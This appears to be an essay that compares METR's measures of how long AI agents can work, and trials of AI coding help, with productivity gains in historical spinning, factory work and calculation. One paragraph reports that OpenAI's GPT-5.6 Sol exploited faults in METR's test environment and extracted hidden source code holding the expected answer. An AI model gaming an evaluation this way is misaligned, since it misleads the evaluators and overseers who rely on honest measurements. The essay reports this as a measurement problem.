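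Real projects also apply a higher standard than passing the tests. METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, had project maintainers review AI solutions that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected about half, often for poor code quality.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure has no fixed maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model runs. Agents, which are language models with tools for running commands and editing files, usually finish a task several times faster than a person when they succeed.

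The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest tasks, which is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

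For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Ignoring failed attempts can make a hard task look short if only the quickest people finish it. But the people METR hires have never seen the code before, so they often need more time than a regular member of the project would.

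METR runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task's length, *h* the 50 percent horizon, and *β* a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It is the Elo formula in another form, with the task as the opponent.

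For example, METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). At 80 percent, (25/137)^*β* must equal 0.25, so *β* is about 0.815. The formula then gives the whole curve.

| Task length for a skilled person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
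| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on the reliability a user needs. Extending the curve to 99 percent reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because a few broken tasks could change it completely.

The 50 percent chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

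### From minutes to a working day

Most of the series below comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the one for Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
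| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon is three hours here instead of 2 hours 17 minutes because METR changed its tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent drop is about a third of a doubling, so over two years of rapid growth it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days by only about four days.

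The choice of period matters much more.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR in July 2025, possible pace in 2024 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| Forum estimate, models of 2024 and 2025 | 3.5 months | 11-fold |
| METR in January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's new suite, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

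The July figure is from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and the forum estimate is from *METR Time Horizons*. All the estimates show fast growth, and most suggest that it sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. But the recent rates are based on a few models with wide margins of error. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months using the middle estimate of 12 hours, every 5.5 months using the low end of the interval, and every 3.5 months using the high end.

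Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that an S-shaped curve fitted the data just as well as an exponential, with growth slowing after June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice the height at which growth starts to slow. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of two or three hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly four to six hours. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview soon appeared to exceed it. The paper's more general argument, that steady exponential growth may be a series of S-curves, each from a new method such as reasoning, has held up better. In that case, growth would stop if new methods stopped arriving.

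The 80 percent horizons are much shorter than the 50 percent ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at about four hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50 percent. The two kinds of horizon have grown at similar rates on METR's tasks, but the 80 percent horizon is more relevant to someone who wants work done without checking every result.

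### Readings above 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model has a 50% chance on each of those five and METR scores one attempt at each, the standard error of the success rate is about 22 percentage points. With a curve as flat as GPT-5's, an error that size moves the estimated horizon by a factor of about three in either direction. The full calculation also uses shorter tasks, but a model that solves nearly all of them could have almost any horizon above their length.

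The lengths of long tasks are also less reliable. The January suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. It now labels every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

In June 2026, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made its time horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) found that the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. That is a 24-fold difference, or about a year and a half of growth at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

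On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder suite of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times are again estimates, so the week is a rough figure.

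The new suite also includes work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

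### The same measure inside companies

Real work is less tidy than METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that agents doing these tasks never have to work with anyone else, rarely have to limit the resources they use, and seldom face consequences for a mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. A model that succeeds on much longer tasks than its predecessor has clearly improved at something, so he goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the measure. But his objections are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a programmer's next day and a half of work.

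OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its researchers gave to agents. Between March and the autumn of 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Fitting a curve like METR's to the midpoints of these ranges gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn. At that rate, the horizon doubles every five or six months, only somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, but it is far shorter than a working week. The researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents as the agents improved.

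The average covers large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

Naam estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of that gap arises because METR timed outsiders. A specialist who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as a much shorter task inside a company. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which unclear instructions and awkward tools could plausibly explain. Naam also finds that the task length for 80 percent success at OpenAI grew slowly between June and October. Agents can get much better at long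 tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two in the title, on its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The same limit appears when progress is measured against cost. METR had agents improve the code in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1 percent had recently cost them very roughly $2,500. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Agents were better value than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, and some weren't at any budget.

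### Trials with programmers

A controlled trial can test whether these abilities save time. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. AI instead increased it by 19 percent, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by about 20 percent.

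The programmers in the trial knew their code extremely well, which left AI little to add, and they used tools from early 2025. The trial is therefore weak evidence about beginners or current models, though it strongly suggests that programmers can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up. In informal polls in 2026, Anthropic's staff guessed that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

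Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with more developers. Those who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, but both margins of error included no effect. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others did not submit tasks they would have hated to do without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the true time saving was likely larger and began redesigning the experiment.

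### More code, fewer extra products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

Brooks's argument about the parts of a job can account for a gap of that size. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes on planning, review, testing and talking to users. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, output rises by 30 percent. Even instant coding would raise it by only 56 percent. The gap may also have other causes, since some of the extra code may have been longer than necessary or never used.

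Checking takes up much of the remaining time. Suppose a task would take a programmer two hours, and an agent gets it right half the time. If the programmer spends half an hour checking the agent's work, and does the task by hand when it is wrong, the task takes 1.5 hours on average, a quarter less than before. If checking takes an hour, the saving disappears. It also disappears with a half-hour check if the programmer knows the code well enough to do the task in one hour, as the developers in METR's first trial often could. So a model's horizon can double several times before it saves an expert much time. Firms may also have to reorganise their work to benefit, as factories did with electric motors.

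Agents do best on large projects when a computer can check their work. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. In nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000, they produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. By comparison, the first Fortran compiler took about 18 person-years.

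The agents had advantages that Backus's team lacked. Compilers were well understood by 2026, and Carlini could use extensive existing tests and compare results with correct ones from GCC, an established compiler. He also put much of his own effort into the testing system that kept the agents on course. Their compiler still needed GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Backus's team had worked hard to make Fortran programs run nearly as fast as hand-written ones, but programs from Claude's compiler ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisation switched off.

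## Earlier mechanisation: spinning, factories and office arithmetic

The programmer who tried Fortran in the 1950s estimated that his job took about a sixth of the time it would have taken by hand. In 1909, the maker of an adding machine claimed the same saving for office clerks. The first spinning machines, in the 1760s and 1770s, let a worker produce three to six times as much yarn as before, but most of the gain in cotton came after the famous inventions. Historians have measured these earlier changes in some detail, so we can judge the recent pace against them.

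### How the spinning machines worked

Spinning turns loose cotton fibres into yarn by stretching them into a thin strand and twisting it so that the fibres grip one another. A hand spinner used a wheel that turned a single spindle. She drew out and twisted a length of roving (lightly twisted cotton), stopped, turned the wheel back a little, and wound the new yarn on before starting the next length.

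James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, copied these movements for many threads at once. A sliding carriage stretched and twisted the roving as it moved out, and the machine wound up the yarn as the carriage moved back in. Richard Arkwright's water-frame, from later in the same decade, spun continuously. Pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before, stretched the cotton, while the spindles twisted it and wound it up. The frame made tight, strong yarn, used mostly for the warp, the lengthwise threads of a cloth.

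Samuel Crompton's mule of about 1779 combined rollers with a moving carriage. It could spin coarse or fine yarn for both the warp and the softer weft that crosses it.

### Threefold at first, a hundredfold later

*After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) estimates that spinning machines raised output per worker by far less than their number of spindles. Each spindle on a machine produced much less yarn than the spindle of a hand wheel, because machines couldn't draw out cotton as deftly as fingers and workers had to keep stopping to mend broken threads. Some historians had assumed that output rose in step with the number of spindles. The paper cites one who thought a worker with an 80-spindle jenny could make 80 times as much yarn as a hand spinner.

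A hank is 840 yards of yarn. A hand spinner made about eight hanks a day. A jenny of the 1770s made 1.6 hanks a day per spindle, so a jenny with 16 spindles made 25.6, or 3.2 times as much as a hand spinner.

| Machine | Spindles | Hanks per spindle per day | Workers per machine | Hanks per worker per day | Multiple of hand output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, 1760s | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
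| Jenny, 1770s | 16 | 1.6 | 1 | 26 | 3.2 |
| Water-frame, 1770s | 48 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51 | 6.4 |
| Mule, 1770s | 48 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 40 | 5 |
| Mule, 1790s | 169 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 141 | 17.6 |
| Throstle, early 1830s | 142 | 4.5 | 0.84 | 761 | 95 |
| Mule, early 1830s | 298 | 3 | 1.08 | 828 | 103.5 |

The throstle was a lighter water-frame in which one long cylinder drove all the spindles. In the worker numbers, a child apparently counts as half an adult.

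The first mules therefore raised output per worker fivefold, and half a century of improvements raised it another twentyfold. Between the 1790s and the early 1830s, the average mule gained 76 percent more spindles, each worker could look after 39 percent more machines, and each spindle produced 140 percent more yarn. Multiplied together, these gains raised output per worker almost sixfold. Builders made the machines larger and faster and powered some of the movements that spinners had made by hand, but hardly any of the improvement came from a new principle.

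The evidence on machine size is unusually good. Maw's team collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements from 1780 to 1835, covering more than 20,000 machines. The average advertised mule had about 100 spindles in the late 1780s, 200 in the late 1790s and over 300 by about 1830. The advertisements leave out small jennies in workers' homes, which were too cheap to advertise. The figures for yarn per spindle come from scattered records and are less certain.

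The starting point is also uncertain. Other historians' estimates for a hand spinner range from about 6.7 to 16 hanks a day, which would put the gain from the first jenny between 1.6 and 3.8 times. The later gains don't depend on the hand-spinning estimate, because they compare one machine with another.

Counting hanks also doesn't measure how fine the yarn was, and the mule's was much finer. Harold Catling, a historian of the mule, estimated that a pound of very fine yarn took 42 working days by hand and less than two on Crompton's first machine. That would be a gain of more than twentyfold, but British spinners didn't make such fine yarn before the mule, so Catling had to use the speed of spinners in India. The smaller figures are a better guide for the ordinary yarn that British workers made by hand.

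Workers also had to clean and straighten the cotton before spinning. With them included, yarn per worker rose from about 94 pounds a year with hand wheels to 187 with early jennies, 894 in 1817 and 2,919 in 1850. This 31-fold rise was much smaller than the hundredfold gain at the spinning machine itself, and it took longer.

### The same goods made twice

In 1894 the US Congress asked its Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how much work machinery saved. His *Hand and Machine Labor* study took five years and filled almost 1,600 pages. For each of 672 products, Wright's staff compared a workshop that used traditional methods with an establishment that used modern machines, and recorded how long every operation took.

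One entry covers steel garden rakes with 14 teeth. Six men at the factory made 300 at a time, in 16 operations. The staff divided the time for each operation by 25 to get the time per dozen. Cutting the iron with water-powered shears took 2 minutes 24 seconds per dozen. One man inspected the rakes and oversaw the works without tools, which took 24 minutes per dozen. Eliminating the cutting time would therefore have saved only a tenth as much time as eliminating his work.

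Wright wanted an average for the whole study but thought it impossible to calculate. More than a century later, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, digitised the data and matched 4,405 hand operations, or groups of operations, with their machine equivalents. They averaged the logarithms of the time ratios, so that an operation taking twice as long would cancel one taking half as long. On average, machine labour took 17.2 percent of the hand time, a 5.8-fold gain, or about 1.8 percent a year if spread over a century. Where a single machine operation replaced several hand operations, the time fell to 6.5 percent of the hand time.

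The saving is slightly larger for whole products. *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) finds that total working time fell about sevenfold, even though machine production added new jobs such as tending the steam engine. Some individual savings were far larger. An earlier report by Wright described three workers with special machines who shaped and fitted 125 to 150 musket stocks a day, while one man with hand tools finished one.

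These gains are probably somewhat larger than typical, because Wright's staff looked for the most modern factories and didn't choose products or establishments at random. About three-quarters of the hand records came from earlier years, one from 1813, so other improvements may account for part of the difference. Atack and colleagues put labour productivity growth in American manufacturing at roughly 1.5 percent a year over the century.

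### How much of the gain came from power?

Only 55 percent of the matched machine operations used steam or water power. The rest also became much faster, which suggests that engines don't explain all of the increase in speed.

The economists compared powered and unpowered operations within the same product. Power cut the time by 65 percent beyond what the unpowered operations saved. Because barely half of the operations had power, it accounts for 32.5 percent of the average gain, measured in logarithms. That is equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 from power and 3.3 from everything else, which multiply to 5.8.

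This probably overstates power's share, since owners would have installed it first where they expected to save the most time. To correct for that, the economists gave a colleague who knew the history of technology a list of the verbs in the hand-labour descriptions. Without consulting the study, the colleague sorted them by whether the activity could have been mechanised by 1900, classing "cutting" and "sewing" as mechanisable and "overseeing" and "finishing" as not. Using only the differences in power that this sorting predicted, the economists lowered their estimate of power's share to 23.5 percent. The margin of error still includes the first estimate, so a quarter to a third is a fair summary.

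In a related calculation, finer division of labour was correlated with another 16 percent of the gain, though it may not have caused it. For example, a shoemaker working by hand performed 72 tasks to make a pair of laced men's shoes. The factory split the work into 173 tasks, 80 of which used steam. The typical worker in the study's factories did only one task.

The factory also skipped some work. The shoemaker carved a wooden model of each customer's feet, which took over 54 minutes a pair, or about 91 hours for 100 pairs. The factory bought models in standard sizes from a supplier and used them for thousands of shoes. Its customers got a standard fit instead of a personal one, so the products were not quite identical, although the staff had tried to match them.

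### Adding up by hand and by machine

Wright's staff could collect thousands of timings but could not combine them, because in 1899 clerks still did most calculations with a pen. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimates that fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the industry began to grow in the 1870s. He sets the speed of hand calculation at 1, roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

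In 1909 Burroughs, an American maker of adding machines, published a comparison in which a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine, a sixfold gain. Burroughs was trying to sell machines, so this is unlikely to be an underestimate. A skilled person using an abacus, a much older tool, could still be faster than one using an electric calculator. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan needed 120.

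Special-purpose machines did better. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, first put to serious use in the 1890 American census, counted people in chosen categories by reading holes in cards. In a test it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, about one every two seconds. But it could not subtract, multiply or divide.

Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the work, estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the war. Growth then suddenly became much faster. The best-fitting date for the change is 1944, though the years on either side fit nearly as well. By 1948 the Manchester Baby could add two numbers in 2,880 microseconds, about 2,400 times as fast as the person in Nordhaus's comparison.

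The summary of the 2007 article puts the total increase from hand calculation to 2006 at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times. The detailed table gives factors of 2 trillion for speed, 7 trillion for calculation per dollar after inflation, and 73 trillion for calculation per hour's wages. Wages rose faster than prices, so the cost of computing fell further relative to wages than to prices.

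No single test works for both an abacus and a modern computer, so Nordhaus joined several together, starting with addition times and ending with sets of programs for tasks such as word processing and simulating fluids. Small errors at each join could have added up, so he checked the index by having a personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By one formula, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

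### Computing since 2006

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022 with a similar method. They matched the prices of ordinary processors to their scores on four standard tests. On average, the cost of computation halved every year and a half between 2000 and 2005, every 3.4 years over the next decade, and only every 21 years between 2015 and 2022.

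Their table gives the decline in cost in 2000–2005 as 19.5 percent a year, but this figure is a base-10 logarithm multiplied by 100. Each year the cost fell to 10^–0.195, or 64 percent, of the previous year's level. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, which would make the same decline about 45. Comparing 19.5 directly with his figure of 64 for the years after 1980 would suggest that progress had slowed by more than two-thirds, when it had slowed by less than a third.

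The 21-year halving time is a weak estimate. Its margin of error runs from 12 years to more than 90, and the cost rose in one of the four tests. Without that test, the halving time would be a little under eight years. But three of the four tests show a clear slowdown after 2015. Around 2005, heat had stopped manufacturers from continuing to raise processor speeds, so they put several processing units on each chip instead. The extra units speed up work that can be split into separate parts, but help much less with a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

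Developers of neural networks use graphics processors, originally designed for video games, because they perform many calculations at once. Their cost per operation halved every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015, and every 3.7 years between 2015 and 2022. At those rates, a dollar bought about ten times as much computation in 2022 as in 2012, while the computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of millions.

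### One table of rates

At a steady logarithmic rate *r* a year, a quantity doubles in ln 2 / *r* years. The gain in Wright's matched factory operations, for example, is 0.0176 a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.0176 = 39 years. The rates below come from the estimates above, except Nordhaus's post-war figures (37 percent a year until 1980 and 64 percent afterwards) and METR's time horizons for AI models.

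| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Yarn per worker, spinning only | 1760s to early 1830s | 10 years |
| Yarn per worker, including preparation | 1760s to 1850 | 17 years |
| Work per hour, matched factory operations | nineteenth century | 39 years |
| Efficiency of calculation | century before the Second World War | 30 years |
| Computation per dollar | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years |
| Computation per dollar | 1980–2006 | 1.1 years |
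| Computation per dollar, ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Computation per dollar, graphics processors | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |
| Length of task at 50 percent success | since 2019 | 3 to 7 months |

The rows in the table measure different things, so the last column does not show that AI is improving more than a hundred times as fast as nineteenth-century factories did.

The factory figures compare hours of human work for nearly identical goods. If a rake takes a sixth of the time it used to, the same workers can make six times as many rakes, or the factory can employ fewer workers.

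Computation per dollar measures the cost of a step, but most people want a finished result. Deep Blue, for instance, was 1,250 times as fast as Belle, but that speed let it look only about two moves further ahead for each side. The Burroughs test timed the clerk as well as the machine. Someone who types the same column into a modern computer still has to press the keys, so the whole job can't be billions of times faster. The later gains matter most where nobody has to type in the numbers.

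The time horizon doesn't measure output per hour. Suppose the best model's horizon rises 30-fold, from four minutes to two hours, which is nearly five doublings. A programmer who hands over two-hour tasks and needs an hour and a half to check each answer saves a quarter of the time, so output rises by only a third.

A fairer comparison is how long people take to do the same work with and without the machine. The jenny cut that time by about 69 percent and the adding machine by 83 percent. AI cut it by 18 percent for the returning programmers in METR's second trial, though that estimate is uncertain. METR timed whole programming tasks, while the older figures each cover one narrow operation. AI models and the ways people use them have also improved since the trial. Still, no controlled measurement yet shows AI saving experienced programmers as much time as the first jennies saved spinners.

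### Why factories waited for the electric motor to pay off

The economic historian Paul David gave a well-known account in 1990 of why a useful machine can take decades to raise productivity. As Maw and colleagues summarise his paper, the benefits of electricity depended on moving from vertical to horizontal factories.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings. Belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. It made sense to build several floors around the engine and to put machines close to a shaft, even when the work had to travel back and forth. At first, many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the same shafts. This saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

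The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines on one floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. This layout often required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still made money. American factories were installing motors in the 1890s, but manufacturing productivity did not rise rapidly until the 1920s.

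Cotton spinners had fewer old factories to protect, but they also took time to adopt new machines. Mules with more than 400 spindles were on sale by 1807, but the average advertised mule did not pass 300 until the late 1820s. Large machines cost more, and some mill owners still thought in 1832 that mules of 264 to 288 spindles were the most profitable. A few jennies were still running in Stockport that year, although the mule had overtaken the jenny about forty years earlier.

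### The speed of adoption, then and now

Successful machines spread quickly once people started using them. Arkwright estimated that English spinners had about 4,200 mule spindles in 1784. Crompton counted 4.2 million in England and Scotland in 1811, a thousandfold rise, or a doubling every 2.7 years. Crompton was seeking money from Parliament for inventing the mule and may have played down its rivals, but he had less reason to get the number of mules badly wrong. On Nordhaus's figures, the total number of calculating machines ever made rose from 8,200 in 1900 to 910,000 in 1920, doubling every 2.9 years.

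AI can spread faster than the spinning mule did because a new user needs only an internet connection. Uploads of machine-made music to Deezer at first doubled about every four months, but most of it has almost no listeners. A mill owner was unlikely to leave a mule idle after paying for it, so the number of mules is a better sign of useful work than the number of uploads.

As of 2026, AI has raised coding activity far more than software releases. Software development looks more like a factory in the early years of the electric motor, when owners attached new motors to the old shafts. On this view, firms have added AI to their existing ways of working, and most of the benefit will come when they reorganise.

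Coyle and Hampton similarly argue that computing power is not what limits productivity, and that firms also need to invest in skills and organisation. Studies they cite find that only a minority of firms become more productive by using digital technology. The factory data fit this argument too, since power explained at most about a third of the time saved by machine production.

Other economists think recent digital inventions are less useful than electricity was. Slow growth after an invention can't settle the question, because a disappointing technology and a good one that firms haven't learned to use would look much the same for years.

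David was writing about computers, and later events give his argument some support. American productivity growth sped up between 1995 and 2005, and Coyle and Hampton cite a research review that gives information technology a major role in that increase. But productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, about a decade before the fall in the cost of computation slowed most sharply.

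## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Calculation became trillions of times cheaper between the age of hand arithmetic and 2006, but machines overtook people faster in some tasks than in others. Chess programs took about half a century to get from beginner to better than any person, while programs that recognise objects in photographs took about three years.

### Crossing the human range

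The research group AI Impacts has estimated crossing times for several tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Better than the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

All these dates involve some judgement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* begins with Arthur Samuel's program, which IBM demonstrated on television in 1956, and ends in 1994 with the program Chinook. That year Chinook drew six games against Marion Tinsley, the best player in the world, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook took the title without winning a game against him, so 1994 may be too early. By 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team had worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the starting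 position, so the crossing took 51 years at most.

Katja Grace had only informed guesses about the early Go programs, which rarely played in human tournaments (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). The end date is more certain, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. By October a new version had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, an advantage of about 360 Elo points.

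The photograph test comes from an annual contest called ImageNet. A program gets five guesses at what a picture shows, and one has to be right. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the "beginners" are five people who tried the task, with a median error rate of 19 percent. The "expert" is the better of two people who had studied the categories, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. AlexNet got 15.3 percent wrong in 2012, and a network called ResNet got about 4.5 percent wrong in 2015. If the weakest beginner, who got 26 percent wrong, were used instead of the median, programs would have passed the beginner level at most a year earlier, because the best program of 2010 got 28.2 percent wrong.

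The expert's skill matters more to how long programs take to go from beginner to expert level. Millions of people play chess seriously, and their ratings run from about 800 to Carlsen's 2882, so a program that gains 50 points a year needs about 42 years to cover that range. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how well a devoted specialist could do. The three years that programs took to go from an untrained person's level to an expert's at this task may partly reflect a lack of human competition. That figure also leaves out at least 14 years of work before programs reached the untrained level.

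### How long recent tests lasted

Benchmarks for language models have stayed difficult only briefly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months, partly on corrected problems. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve, appeared in March 2025, when the best systems scored in single digits. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent. Scores have risen more slowly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from specialists in many subjects. The best models scored below 10 percent at its launch in January 2025, and Deep Think scored 48.4 percent without tools 13 months later.

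These months are not directly comparable with the 49 years for chess. As in Roser's chart, the count starts late, because researchers tend to choose tests that machines may soon pass. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) similarly notes that well-known problems in computing may be well known because progress on them was unusually fast. Grace puts more trust in problems that people singled out early. By that standard, the slow progress in chess is the best evidence here, since programmers chose the game in the 1940s.

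The way designers choose questions can also exaggerate the early gains. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question in a group right. If the designers keep only the questions it misses on one attempt, its starting score is zero, but on a second attempt it would get about half of them right without having improved.

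Still, selection can't explain all of the rise. The makers of these tests looked for problems that machines would keep failing, but machines solved many of them within about a year.

### The growth of training compute

One cause of the recent gains is that developers train their systems with far more computation. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for 123 notable systems. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. After that it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the earlier rate gives a 64-fold increase and the later one about a millionfold.

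The early rate is estimated from only 19 systems, and its range of error is 17 to 29 months. From late 2015, companies also trained some much larger models, whose training compute doubled about every ten months. Sevilla's team thought these might form a separate trend but weren't confident.

Growth was still fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated that November, estimated it at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, or one doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold a year.

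Most of this growth comes from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Together these rates imply 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured fivefold. Some of the extra money pays for longer training runs, which have grown about 1.4-fold a year in length. Epoch AI does not expect this lengthening to continue much past 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

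### Computing power and better methods

More computation helps, but programmers also find ways to do more with the same amount. Grace compared the gains from each in logic puzzles, chess, Go, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

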